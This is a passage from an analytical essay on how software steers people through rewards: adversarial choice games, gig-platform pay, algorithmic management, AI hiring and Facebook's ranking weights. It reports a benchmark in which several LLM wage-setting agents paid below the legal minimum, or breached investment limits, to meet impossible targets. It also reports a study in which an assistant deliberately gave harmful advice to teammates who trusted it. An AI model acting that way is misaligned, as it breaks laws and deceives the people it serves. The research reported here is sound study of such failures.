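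A second version had to make the two players' total earnings as equal as possible. If the investor hands over 10 units, for instance, the adversary receives 30 and can return 10, leaving both with 20. If the investor hands over fewer than 5, the investor comes out ahead even when the adversary keeps everything, so the fair version also began with generous repayments to encourage bigger investments. But it later kept repaying in proportion to what the investor handed over, and it left a smaller gap between the players than either of the other programs. The researchers had changed only the score the program tried to maximise. An investor who saw the generous early rounds would have had trouble telling which version they were playing with.

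### A competition to steer people

*From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) introduced the game with two squares and announced an open competition to find the best way of steering people's choices in it. The organisers wanted to know whether mathematical models of choice would do better than rules of thumb from psychology. Entrants could submit a static reward schedule, fixed in advance and the same for every player, or a dynamic one, which responded to each player's choices.

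There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ static schedules that put 25 rewards on each option. An obvious schedule puts the target's rewards at the beginning and the other option's at the end. In Dan and Loewenstein's simulations, this schedule got a Q-learning program to pick the target 55 per cent of the time. A static schedule optimised for Q-learning raised that to 64 per cent and a dynamic one to 70 per cent, but schedules optimised for a model other than Q-learning got only 52 or 53 per cent.

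The results came out in 2025, after 3,521 people had played. A dynamic algorithm scored highest. In *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) call it RaCaS, for "Regularity as Carrot and Stick". Its designers had tested earlier schedules on colleagues. In *Behind RaCaS*, their account of the work, they recall that these colleagues kept saying they had worked out the logic, which suggested that people might be drawn to a pattern for its own sake.

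RaCaS first rewards every second pick of the target, then every third, every fourth and every fifth, and later rewards picks more often again. A player who stays with the target can work out each new pattern and see it confirmed. If she tries the other option, the pattern stops until she commits to the target again. RaCaS mostly places the other option's rewards on turns when the target is also about to give one, and leaves any that remain for the last few turns.

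The 262 people who played against RaCaS picked the target 69.8 per cent of the time. About three quarters of the rewards a typical player found came from the target, so the evidence they saw favoured it. This preference slightly reduced the number of rewards they found. Players who picked the target between 40 and 60 per cent of the time found 28 rewards on average, while the rest found 24.6. As a group, RaCaS players found about as many rewards as they would have by picking at random.

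*Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), the organisers' paper, seems to conclude the opposite, that quantitative models shaped behaviour best. According to Hebrew University's news release about the paper, *Beyond intuition* (2025), the winning schedule used a model called CATIE, which combines several tendencies, such as following trends and repeating the last choice. That schedule did significantly better than those built on Q-learning or on intuition alone.

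The two papers are compatible if the organisers' ranking covers the static schedules, which it almost certainly does, since RaCaS beat every other entry in both tracks. Even among static schedules, mathematics gave only a small advantage. The RaCaS team's best static entry, designed by intuition, got about 64 per cent, and *Behind RaCaS* reports that this was not significantly different from the winner's score.

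| Method | Who played | Picks of the target | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static, target's rewards first | Q-learning program | 55% | Dan and Loewenstein |
| Static, optimised for Q-learning | Q-learning program | 64% | Dan and Loewenstein |
| Dynamic, optimised for Q-learning | Q-learning program | 70% | Dan and Loewenstein |
| Static, designed by intuition | People | about 64% | *Behind RaCaS* |
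| Dynamic, designed by intuition (RaCaS) | People | 69.8% | Shani-Narkiss and colleagues |
| Dynamic, trained on a model of people | People | 70% | Dezfouli and colleagues |

Exact comparisons are risky because the groups of players differed, but responding to each person seems to matter more than whether the method began with an equation or an intuition. Because RaCaS also responded to each person, it is hard to say how much of its success came from its regular patterns. A dynamic schedule without them might have done nearly as well, and the 2020 adversary is some evidence that it would have.

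### Detecting the steering afterwards

A player can't easily discover any of this herself, because she never sees the rewards she missed, but someone with a record of her choices might. In *Attractor Inversion* (2026), George, Iyer and colleagues fitted neural networks with just four internal units each to records of people playing the two-option game and the space-bar task. Networks this small are easy to inspect, and Ji-An, Benna and Mattar had found in *Discovering Cognitive Strategies with Tiny Recurrent Neural Networks* that networks with one to four units predict people's and animals' choices in six learning tasks as well as larger ones do.

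George and colleagues examined where a person's preference would settle if an option kept giving no reward. This point was slightly negative in ordinary play, at −0.24, but +1.11 with an adversary in control. They interpret this to mean that the adversary changes how people respond to results in general, rather than influencing each choice separately. They propose that an auditor could calculate this point for every user of a service and flag those whose value drifts outside the normal range.

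The same method could help a manipulator. People's earlier play predicted fairly well how far the adversary would shift their choices (a correlation of −0.60), and 36 per cent of people resisted it. A company that knew this could target everyone except the resistant third. Choices could also drift for innocent reasons. If one delivery zone starts to pay better, couriers will change their habits, and an auditor would need the reward records as well as the choices to distinguish this from manipulation.

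### Rules designed for the people they steer

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) used almost the same method in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* to find rules that people would vote for. Four players each receive some coins and decide how many to put into a shared fund. The fund grows by 60 per cent, and a rule then divides it among them. In most games one player starts with 10 coins and the other three with fewer.

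Suppose the others start with 2 coins each and put in everything, while the rich player puts in 5 of her 10. The fund grows from 11 to 17.6. An equal split gives everyone 4.4. Paying people in proportion to what they put in gives the rich player 8 and the others 3.2 each. Paying them by the *share* of their coins that they put in gives the rich player about 2.5 and the others about 5 each. This last rule favors people who started with little, but the rich player gets back only about half of the 5 coins she put in, so she may well stop contributing.

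The researchers trained artificial players on records of human games, then trained an agent to design a rule that would win the artificial players' votes. The agent's rule mostly paid people by the share they gave, but returned almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half. In games with new human players, the rule won 66.2 per cent of votes against the equal split, 60.8 per cent against payment by amount and 54.5 per cent against payment by share. In the most unequal games, it had no reliable advantage over payment by share.

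It also won 62.4 per cent of votes against human referees, whom the researchers had trained for about an hour and paid £2 per vote. It beat a rule designed for perfectly rational players instead of imitations of real ones, too. The losing rule paid out mainly to the three poorer players, and the rich one soon stopped contributing. As before, the successful rule depended on an accurate model of people, but this time they benefited from it.

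A later study, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), gave an agent continuing control over a shared pool of 200 units. In every round the agent allocated units to four people, who could keep them or return some, and whatever they returned grew by 40 per cent. When the agent always shared equally, people kept too much and the pool usually ran out. When it allocated units in proportion to what each person had last returned, anyone who returned nothing got nothing from then on, and no game ended with all four still taking part.

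The trained agent cut people off too, but typically for only one to five rounds, and then coaxed them back with a generous offer. Sixty-five per cent of its games lasted to the fortieth round, and in more than half of those all four players were still active. Its offers predicted people's later returns better than people's past returns predicted its offers. Koster and colleagues take this to mean that the agent influenced the players more than they influenced it.

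They then wrote a simple rule that imitates the agent. It shares a fraction (R/200)²² of the allocation equally, where R is the size of the pool, and the rest in proportion to what people last returned. The equal part is about 32 per cent when the pool is at 190, and 10 per cent when it is at 180. A retrained version of the agent produced somewhat more money than this rule, but players found the rule fairer and easier to understand, and said they would rather play under it again. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because the researchers explained to players how the rule worked but told them only what the agent was aiming for. Even so, the result suggests that people may not have to give up much money to get a rule that someone can explain to them.

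In these games the players benefited from the steering, and in the 2022 study they could vote on it. But the researchers chose what the agents should maximise and decided when to end the experiment. The 2022 paper rejects "AI government" and recommends using such agents to develop policies that elected people then carry out.

### How much carries over to real life

Someone who plays against RaCaS and picks evenly earns only about 3.4 cents more than other players, so almost nobody has a reason to keep notes or look hard for a trick. A courier whose rent depends on the result has much more reason to. The players also had no reason to prefer either square (v was the same for both, in the earlier model's terms), so even a slight difference in apparent rewards could change their choice. The driver who valued the short trip 4 more than the long one would be harder to sway, but the experiments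 don't measure how much harder.

Real workers can talk to each other. If the players had been able to compare results, they could soon have learned that the neglected square gave rewards just as often. People in the shared-pool study couldn't talk or organise either. The researchers prevented this on purpose because earlier work had shown that people who can organise often manage a shared resource by themselves. Players also couldn't leave for another game with better rewards. However, contact with other people isn't complete protection. In *Learning to Lie*, an AI assistant learned a model of how much its teammates trusted it, and used that model to give bad advice that harmed the results of a team of three people answering trivia questions together. The assistant had no control over rewards.

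The sessions were short, and it isn't clear whether longer ones would weaken the effect. *From self-interest to collective action* (Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues, 2025) found that suggesting a default amount for people to take from a shared resource changed how much they took only temporarily. But when the shared-pool agent played three games in a row with the same people, their earnings rose from the first game to the third, possibly because the agent was making them better off and they had more reason to go along with it as they learned about it. A controller working against people's interests couldn't count on them becoming more cooperative in this way.

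There is also reason to expect smaller effects outside the laboratory. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite an analysis of nudges (small changes to how a choice is presented) that corrected for researchers' tendency to publish only successes and found an average effect of 0.04 standard deviations. The effect of RaCaS was 1.16. They still describe 69.8 per cent as a lower bound on what their algorithm could do, because they chose many of its settings arbitrarily. That is reasonable for this game, but the effect may not be as large on decisions people care about.

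Other differences favour the controller. A real company doesn't have to give every option the same total reward, so it can pay more for the choices it wants as well as control when rewards arrive. It can also watch the same person for years instead of 100 clicks. The artificial player of 2020 was tiny, and a company with millions of records could build a much better one, though a larger model isn't necessarily accurate. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a large model of human choice, on a game in which the better of two options became the worse one halfway through. In some runs the simulated player never adapted. A controller that practised on such a player would be learning to steer behaviour unlike a real person's.

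Together, the experiments are good evidence that a program can steer people without paying them more when they are nearly indifferent between the options and can judge them only by their own results. App-based workers often face choices like this, such as which of two similar areas to wait in. For choices like whether to quit, the size of the reward and the person's alternatives probably matter far more than the timing of the reward.

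### When incentives backfire

All of these programs could adjust based on the result of each move. A controller who simply penalizes something and expects less of it may get more. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) followed ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. From the fifth week, six of the centres charged parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) for collecting a child more than ten minutes late. Those six centres each averaged 8 late pick-ups a week before the fine and about 16 while it was in force. They dropped the fine at the start of week 17, and the average over the last four weeks was nearly 19. The four centres without a fine had no such rise.

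In the simple model, a fine makes r negative for coming late, so lateness should fall. It can rise only if v changes as well. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents had been holding back because they didn't know what would happen if they were late too often, and perhaps feared that the centre would expel their child. Parents then learned from the fine that the worst consequence was $2.70. This would explain why ending the fine didn't reduce lateness, since parents couldn't unlearn that. Another popular explanation is that the fine turned a favour from the teachers into a service that parents could buy with a clear conscience.

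A much larger fine would surely have worked, as they acknowledge. The finding may also be less general than its fame suggests. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described the situation to people in an online survey for *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, and a fine reduced how late respondents expected to be. However, people predicting their own behaviour in an imaginary day-care centre may just give the sensible answer, so the survey is weak evidence against a field study with 20 weeks of real pick-ups.

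Rewards can also affect people's choices after the rewards stop. *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (1999), by the psychologist Edward Deci and colleagues, combined 128 studies of what people choose to do after a reward ends. People who had been rewarded for doing an activity, finishing it or doing it well later chose to do it less than people who had not been rewarded, by 0.28 to 0.40 standard deviations. People who had been praised chose to do it more. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, a recent review, reports that the reduction was larger in children than in college students, and that 65 datasets on people with intellectual and developmental disabilities showed no effect on average.

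This is a problem for a controller who wants people to carry on without rewards, but one who intends to keep rewarding them may not mind, and may even gain from it. For example, a volunteer who enjoys checking facts for a website might lose interest after she starts to receive points for each correction. In that case v has fallen, and the points have to make up the difference. She does the same work as before, but whoever awards the points can now stop it by withholding them.

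## Pay, hiring and dismissal decided by algorithms

Software already awards points like these at work. In a telephone survey of 70,316 people across the European Union in late 2024 and early 2025, 13 per cent of workers said that an automatic system gives them points, prizes, stars or something similar for meeting targets, and 7 per cent said that a system can cancel or suspend their shifts if their score falls too low. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) classifies both as algorithmic management, meaning software that assigns, monitors, evaluates, pays or disciplines workers. Much of this software is simple, and some of it involves no AI.

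### How common it is

Employers report far more algorithmic management than workers do. In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a survey of more than 6,000 middle managers in six member countries. In the United States, 90 per cent said that their firm used at least one software tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate staff. The average across France, Germany, Italy and Spain was 79 per cent, and in Japan it was 40 per cent. In the four European countries, 69 per cent of firms used software to instruct workers, 67 per cent to monitor them and 35 per cent to evaluate them. Across all six countries, 23 per cent of firms used software to reward good performance and 14 per cent to penalise poor performance.

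Those are percentages of firms, so a company that uses a tool on one team counts the same as one that uses it to manage its whole workforce. The OECD also counts software that only collects data, such as an electronic timesheet. Surveys of workers better measure how many people these systems reach. Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working life, published the newest European figures in October 2026 in *Algorithmic management in European workplaces*, using data collected in 2024. For the United States, Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) reports results from a 2024 survey of 1,273 workers.

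| What the software does | EU workers (Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues) | EU employees (Eurofound) | US workers (Equitable Growth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets hours or shifts | 24% | 10% | 34% |
| Assigns tasks | 21% | 18% | 32% |
| Monitors | 37% (hours worked) | 19% (performance) | 37% (productivity) |
| Rewards with points or prizes | 13% | – | – |
| Cancels shifts over low scores | 7% | – | – |

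The two European surveys probably disagree about scheduling because they worded the question differently. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues asked whether people automatically receive their shifts through a device such as a phone or an app. Someone whose manager writes the rota and posts it in an app could well say yes. Eurofound asked whether a computer program determines people's working hours, so its 10 per cent is probably closer to the share of people whose hours are decided by software.

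Employers that use software to assign work don't necessarily use it to discipline workers. In Finland, 35 per cent of workers get their tasks automatically but only 1 per cent could lose shifts over a low score. In Spain the figures are 30 and 16 per cent. Only about 2 per cent of EU workers are subject to every type of digital monitoring and algorithmic management that Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues identified. Online platforms monitor their workers much more heavily. According to Eurofound's *Algorithmic control*, platforms track the time of 68 per cent of those aged 50 to 65 and 80 per cent of younger workers.

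People under these systems report more pressure. In Eurofound's October report, they were more likely to say that targets and machines set their pace. They also had more job strain, especially if software scheduled their hours or monitored their performance; the link was weakest for automatic task allocation. The American survey found that the more intensely software monitored people, the more they felt they had to work faster than was healthy or safe, and the more anxiety and injuries they reported. Neither survey can show that the software caused this, because firms may install monitoring in jobs that were already hard, though people who know that a program is counting their output have an obvious reason to speed up.

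### How an app prices a trip

Points are a minor reward compared with pay, which software also sets on ride-hailing platforms. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) describes how Uber's system changed in the UK. At first, passengers paid for time and distance, and Uber kept a fixed 20 per cent of the fare, later 25 per cent. A driver could work out her pay from the fare, and she earned more whenever Uber charged the passenger more.

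In February 2023 Uber announced dynamic pricing in London, and by that summer it applied across the UK. Software now calculates the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip, based on the pick-up and drop-off points, the time, how likely each side is to cancel, and other factors that Uber doesn't disclose. The driver sees what she would earn and accepts or declines. She doesn't see the fare, and Uber forbids her to ask the passenger about it.

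Separating the passenger's fare from the driver's pay lets Uber pay each driver the least they will accept. Suppose two passengers each pay £16 for similar trips. One driver would accept £9, and the other would accept no less than £12. With a fixed cut of 25 per cent, both drivers get £12 and Uber keeps £8 in total. If the software offers each driver their minimum, the drivers get £9 and £12, and Uber keeps £11.

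The software could find those minimums by lowering its offers until a driver declines, then raising them slightly. Each answer would affect the next offer, and a driver who accepted everything would reveal that she will work for low pay. Declining bad offers would help her only if Uber needed her in particular. If ten other drivers are waiting nearby, only one of them has to accept.

Binns and colleagues' data can't show whether accepting a low offer leads Uber to send a driver more low offers. Uber's chief executive told investors in February 2024 that the company was focusing on targeting trips at drivers according to their preferences and behaviour, "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver". That makes it very likely that drivers' past choices affect some of their later offers, but it doesn't establish this particular effect.

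Drivers also suspect that declining trips brings them fewer offers. One told the researchers that after rejecting two jobs he would wonder, "Is the system trying to ignore me?", and feel that he had to accept the next one whether it suited him or not. The penalty he feared may not exist, but to test his suspicion he would have to decline many more trips and lose the money. A secret rule can therefore deter people from doing things it doesn't penalise.

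### What happened to drivers' pay

UK data protection law lets people demand a copy of the data a company holds about them. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that campaigns for gig workers, made such requests to Uber for 258 drivers. Binns and colleagues analysed the resulting records of more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

Adjusted for inflation, drivers' average pay per hour logged in to the app fell from £22.20 in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after. Drivers paid for fuel, insurance and maintenance out of this. Pay per hour spent carrying a passenger or driving to collect one fell much less, from £37.01 to £35.91. The ratio of these two rates suggests that drivers were on a job for about 60 per cent of their logged-in time before the change and 53 per cent after it. Most of the fall therefore came from drivers waiting longer for jobs. The pricing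 software may not have caused this, because Uber had also taken on many new drivers, and more people sharing the same work would wait longer under any pay rule.

Among the 114 drivers with records covering both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. Those whose pay held up tended to accept more of the trips they were offered. That could be because Uber rewarded acceptance, or because drivers who happen to get good offers have more reason to accept them.

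Uber's average cut stayed at 25 per cent, while its median cut rose to 29 per cent. This can happen because the cut now varies so much. On some trips Uber took more than half of the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid, which pulled the average down. It also took a larger percentage of expensive fares, so its share of all fares combined was probably higher than 25 per cent. Binns and colleagues calculate that fares minus driver pay came to £8.47 for each hour drivers spent on trips between January 2020 and February 2022, and £11.70 between March 2023 and October 2024. They don't describe these figures as adjusted for inflation, so the real rise may be well below the 38 per cent they report.

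Their evidence that pay became unpredictable is weaker. They trained statistical models on one year's trips and tested how well these predicted pay in another year, using a score on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. A model trained on 2022 scored −54 for 2023, far worse than guessing the average. But models trained on 2016 and 2017, when Uber was also using its old formula, scored 0.68 and 0.79 for 2023. The 2022 model may have failed partly because Uber changed how it recorded fares that February. A model trained on 2023 scored 0.89 for 2024, so pay still followed a regular rule after the change. Drivers could in principle learn the new rule, at least until Uber next altered it.

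The sample is also small and self-selected, at 258 out of about 100,000 UK drivers. People who sign up with a campaign group may be more likely to have had trouble with Uber. The study compares the periods before and after Uber introduced dynamic pricing, so it can't separate the effect of the new software from changes in demand, traffic or the number of drivers.

Uber rejected the findings. In the BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*, the company calls some of the claims "totally false" and says it does not recognise the figures. It says drivers see what a trip will pay before they accept it and get a weekly summary of how fares were split, and that its average percentage has been stable for several years. Binns and colleagues also found that the mean was stable. Uber has the records of every driver in the country, so it could settle most of the dispute by publishing figures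 for all of them.

### Different pay for similar work

In *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023), the legal scholar Veena Dubal uses the title's term for paying individual workers different hourly rates for broadly similar work, using changing formulas based on detailed data about their behaviour, their location, and supply and demand. The discrimination doesn't have to involve race or sex. Dubal objects that workers can no longer predict what an hour's work will earn or whether working harder will earn them more, and compares this to gambling in a casino that always comes out ahead.

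Uber's answer about upfront prices deals with part of this objection. A driver who sees £9 on the screen has enough information to decide whether to take that trip, but the price of one trip is little help in deciding where to wait, which hours to work or whether to buy a car for the job. Variable pay also has benefits. Raising offers when drivers are scarce can get someone home from a remote village at night, and some drivers in the UK sample did better under the new system. This supports paying more for trips that are hard to fill, but not paying two drivers differently for the same trip because one of them has accepted low offers before.

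*Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* (Richardson, 2026) reports that Worker Info Exchange International has sued Uber in Amsterdam over dynamic pay, on behalf of drivers in seven European countries. The group claims that affected UK drivers have lost an average of £5,300 a year since 2021. It also alleges that the pay system breaches privacy law (Booth, 2026, *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*). The £5,300 is the group's own estimate, and it isn't independent of the Oxford study, because a sister organisation of the group obtained the data for that study.

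On these platforms, companies dismiss workers by blocking their accounts, as Favor did to Lucy M., and the group has beaten Uber over such dismissals before. Worker Info Exchange International's *Has Uber’s dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?* lists a successful challenge to "robo-firing" in 2023. In that case, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part in decisions to block drivers over alleged fraud. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the staff had formal authority but little real authority.

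### Getting hired by software

*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) describes how recruitment software has developed from tools that score one CV against one job into agents that search the web for candidates, compare them with a list of criteria and prepare a shortlist. Some can also contact people on their own, much as Luna did for Andon Market.

There is much less evidence that these systems choose well. Zhao and Wei examined 40 works in detail, and none showed that software could safely make the final decision to hire. Developers often judge their systems by clicks, applications or recruiters' responses. But a candidate may get few clicks because she is unqualified, or because the software put her on page six of the results. A system can therefore predict these responses more accurately without helping a company hire better people. None of the 40 works tested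 usefulness, fairness, privacy and security together. Zhao and Wei selected the works to illustrate how the field developed, so other research may have filled some of these gaps.

Applicants change their behaviour when they expect an AI to assess them. In *AI assessment changes human behavior* (2025), Jonas Goergen, Emanuel de Bellis and Anne-Kathrin Klesse report 12 studies with more than 13,000 participants. Those who expected an AI assessor presented themselves as more analytical, and played down their intuition and emotions, compared with those who expected a human. The researchers attribute this to a common belief that AI gives more weight to analytical qualities. The effect weakened when they got participants to question that belief.

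The applicants emphasised their analytical side because they thought the software would reward it. No employer had asked for this, and it could happen even if the software had no such preference. An employer who wants warm, perceptive nurses could therefore receive many applications that stress logic, and reject good candidates because they hid the qualities the job requires. If developers later train the software on those applications and the people hired from them, it could learn to favour analytical self-descriptions, as the applicants had wrongly assumed it already did.

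Applicants may also gain from letting an AI write for them. In *AI–AI bias* (2025), Walter Laurito and colleagues, including Jan Kulveit, who also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, had language models choose between two items, such as consumer products, scientific papers or films, one described by a person and the other by a language model. The models tended to choose the item that a model had described. Human judges preferred the AI descriptions less strongly, which suggests that better writing doesn't fully explain the models' choices. The study used models that are now old and didn't test job applications, so the size of any effect in hiring is uncertain.

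Even a mild preference for AI-written letters would matter where many people compete. Suppose that software compares equally good applicants in pairs, one with an AI-written letter and one without, and picks the one with the AI-written letter 60 per cent of the time. Applicants who used AI then get 60 interviews for every 40 that go to the others, so using AI makes a person 50 per cent more likely to get an interview. In the model of steering by reward, the software has attached a positive r to using AI, although nobody decided that it should.

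Other applicants will notice and start using AI as well. Once they all do, nobody has an advantage, but anyone who stops goes back to the worse odds. Laurito and colleagues call the cost of keeping up a "gate tax", since people would have to pay the companies that sell good models just to be considered. A free model might be good enough, so most people might pay little, but someone who writes well and wants to use her own words would still be at a disadvantage.

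### AI agents that set wages

An employer can also put an AI agent in charge of pay and give it a target. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether agents obey rules that conflict with their target. In its 828 cases, the agent manages investments, trades securities, advises clients, sets wages or sets prices on an online platform. The agent acts through software tools, so a program can compare the wage it enters with the legal minimum. In some cases the user asks the agent to break a rule. In others the pressure comes from someone else, such as a manager or client, or only from the target.

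All eight models tested broke rules, in 8.5 to 40.6 per cent of their actions. Hiring and wage-setting were among the worst areas. Six of the models broke a rule in more than 40 per cent of their actions in these areas, for example by recommending a lower salary for a woman than for a man with the same profile. The other two broke rules less often: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 21 per cent and the Chinese model GLM-5 in 15.5 per cent.

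A longer test shows how a target alone can lead to illegal pay. Agents set wages over 30 rounds, with a memory of earlier rounds, and the target for labour costs became stricter every ten rounds. In the last ten it was 2,200 yuan, while the minimum wage was 2,320, so no legal wage could meet it. All eight models paid legal wages for the first 20 rounds. Then five of them started to pay less than the minimum:

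| Model | Illegal wages in the last ten rounds |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 67% |
| o3-mini | 47% |
| GPT-5.4, Gemini-2.5-Flash, GLM-5 | 0% |

When Ling and colleagues kept the target at its original level for all 30 rounds, no model paid an illegal wage. An owner who watched an agent comply perfectly for 20 rounds would have had no warning of how it would behave under a stricter target.

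A model that obeys the wage law may still break other rules. In the same kind of test with investments, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 exceeded the legal limit on risky holdings in at least 90 per cent of their actions when they had a target for returns that they couldn't reach legally. None of the models exceeded the limit when a user directly told them to. An employer who would never order an illegal wage, and whose agent would refuse such an order, might still get one by asking for lower costs.

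These were simulations, and the models weren't the newest available. Ling and colleagues also didn't compare the models with human managers, who sometimes underpay people too when given impossible targets. A company could prevent this failure with a few lines of code that reject any wage below the minimum. A check for discrimination would be much harder to write, because each salary can look reasonable until someone compares it with the others.

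### Has anyone lost authority?

Researchers have measured changes in drivers' pay, in how people present themselves, and in what agents do in simulations. Any loss of human authority has to be inferred from these results, and the answer depends on which humans are meant. UK drivers lost a pay formula they could check. They already had little say over their pay, and one said that drivers agreed to dynamic pricing because "we do not have any other option". Any control they lost went to Uber, whose managers chose the new system and could abandon it, so this is a case of humans using software to gain power over other humans.

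The OECD survey gives mixed evidence on whether managers are losing authority to the software. Among managers who use these tools, 27 per cent reported trouble following the software's reasoning, and 28 per cent said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision. Yet 60 per cent thought the tools had improved their own decisions, partly by giving them more autonomy.

Aghion and Tirole's model can explain how managers could feel more autonomous while software gains real authority. For example, a manager might at first know enough to decide 30 per cent of cases herself (E = 0.3), while simple software produces a useful recommendation in 20 per cent (e = 0.2). The software then settles 0.7 × 0.2 = 14 per cent of cases, and the remaining 56 per cent have no good answer from either. Better software gives her more information, which raises E to 0.5, and produces useful recommendations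 far more often, which raises e to 0.9. She now decides half of the cases herself, but the software settles 45 per cent. Both shares rise because the cases with no good answer from either fall to 5 per cent.

Surveying managers about their autonomy would detect only the first of these changes. To detect the second, researchers would need to know how often managers overrule the software, and whether they looked into the cases where they let its decision stand.

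## Approval and attention as rewards: feeds and chatbots

Software also controls rewards other than money. A social media feed determines how many people see a post, and a chatbot can tell its user that they were right. Approval costs a chatbot's owner almost nothing, so the chatbot can supply it whenever people ask. Attention is scarcer because a person can read only so many posts in an evening. When a feed moves one party's message to the top, it pushes another party's down.

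### How a feed rewards people who post

For each post that it could show a reader, a ranking system estimates how likely that reader is to like it, comment on it or share it. In simplified form, it multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and puts the highest totals near the top:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(share) + …

People still give the likes. But they can only like what they see, so the company that sets the weights strongly influences who gets likes.

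Likes seem to work as rewards. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (Lindström, Bellander and colleagues, 2021) analysed more than a million posts and found that Instagram users posted much as an animal would when learning by trial and error to get more reward. *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* (Turner, Gunschera and colleagues, 2026) adapted a model of how rats adjust the speed of their lever pressing to get food, replacing the food with likes and the pressing with how soon a person posts again.

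Turner and colleagues compared seven versions of the model on records from 2,696 Twitter users. The version that fitted best combined reward learning with habit. When a post got more likes than the user's recent ones, the next post tended to come sooner. The effect was small, and the typical user averaged only about one like per post. The most frequent posters were also the most habitual, and in one version of the model they seemed to slow down less when they got fewer likes than expected. Likes may therefore matter more for getting someone to start posting than for keeping them posting. The researchers found no link between wellbeing and how much someone relied on reward or habit.

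These are records of ordinary use, not experiments, so other causes could explain part of the pattern. During an election, for example, a user might get more likes and also have more to say.

Readers also reward some kinds of language more than others. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* reports Brady and colleagues' finding that, in tweets on contentious topics, each word with both moral and emotional content was associated with about 20 per cent more retweets. Three such words would mean about 73 per cent more (1.2³ ≈ 1.73). If people learn from likes and shares, they might learn to write more angrily, but Turner and colleagues didn't test this because they measured when people post rather than what they write.

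### Facebook changes the weights

In January 2018 Facebook changed its feed to favour what it called meaningful social interactions. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that contact with friends and family was better for people than passively watching videos. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), published in the Wall Street Journal, reported another motive found in the company's internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using the site.

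Facebook counted interactions on a points system. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction 5 and a significant comment 30, with multipliers that depended on how the people involved knew each other. Leaving the multipliers out, here is how two invented posts would score:

| Interaction | Points each | Family photo | Attack on a political rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 200 | 50 |
| Angry reactions | 5 | 0 | 40 |
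| Significant comments | 30 | 3 | 25 |
| Total points | | 290 | 1,000 |

The photo gets four times as many likes, but the attack gets more than three times as many points, mostly because people argue in the comments. Facebook later reduced the angry emoji's weight in stages, to zero by October 2020. In this example, that change would remove only 200 of the attack's 1,000 points.

In an internal report from April 2019, two Facebook researchers described a Polish party whose social media team estimated that the share of its posts that were negative had risen from half to 80 per cent, which the team attributed to the new ranking. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried not to rely on them, but "you use what works". Some European parties told Facebook that they had even shifted their policy positions to do better on the site. Publishers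 had the same complaint. Jonah Peretti, who ran BuzzFeed, wrote to Facebook that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

This is good evidence that people who ran party accounts believed the feed rewarded attacks, but weaker evidence that parties changed their behaviour as a result. The 80 per cent figure is one unnamed team's estimate of its own posts, and a team that has run a nasty campaign has a reason to blame Facebook.

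A Washington Post report, carried by Stars and Stripes (2021), checked the complaints against public data. Dominik Batorski of the analytics firm Sotrender found that after 2018 the main Polish parties' negative posts were more likely to be shared widely, whereas a mix of positive and negative posts had done well before. The parties' own behaviour fits the complaints less well. Civic Platform seems to have turned more negative in 2015, when it lost elections, and its rival Law and Justice became more positive on its main page after 2018. But Batorski examined only official pages, and the parties made many of their attacks elsewhere.

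So the reward probably changed in the way the parties described, but how much the parties changed in response is uncertain. Evidence from other countries has similar problems. Insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43 per cent in 15 months, but that period began with clashes over Catalan independence, which would have made people angrier under any ranking. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* reports that US researchers thought the change might have doubled the shares of local Republican parties' posts relative to Democratic ones, but said the cause was difficult to establish.

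A ranking change can also make the average political message angrier without any party changing how it posts, if parties that suit the ranking grow and the others shrink. Confederation, a far-right Polish party formed in late 2018, was already good at what its social media chief, Tomasz Grabarczyk, called "emotional messages". It won 7 per cent of the vote a year later, and Grabarczyk attributed about 70 per cent of that result to Facebook. The left-wing party Razem had little success when it tried short videos and posting in groups.

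Nobody at Facebook seems to have wanted angrier political parties, but people there could have changed the rule sooner. Data scientists proposed removing a boost for posts that were likely to travel down long chains of reshares. Facebook did this for civic and health content in spring 2020. When staff proposed going further, Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch the change if it materially reduced interaction, according to an internal memo. The company still had most of its authority over the feed, but Zuckerberg had heard about the side effect and cared more about interaction.

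### Chatbots that agree

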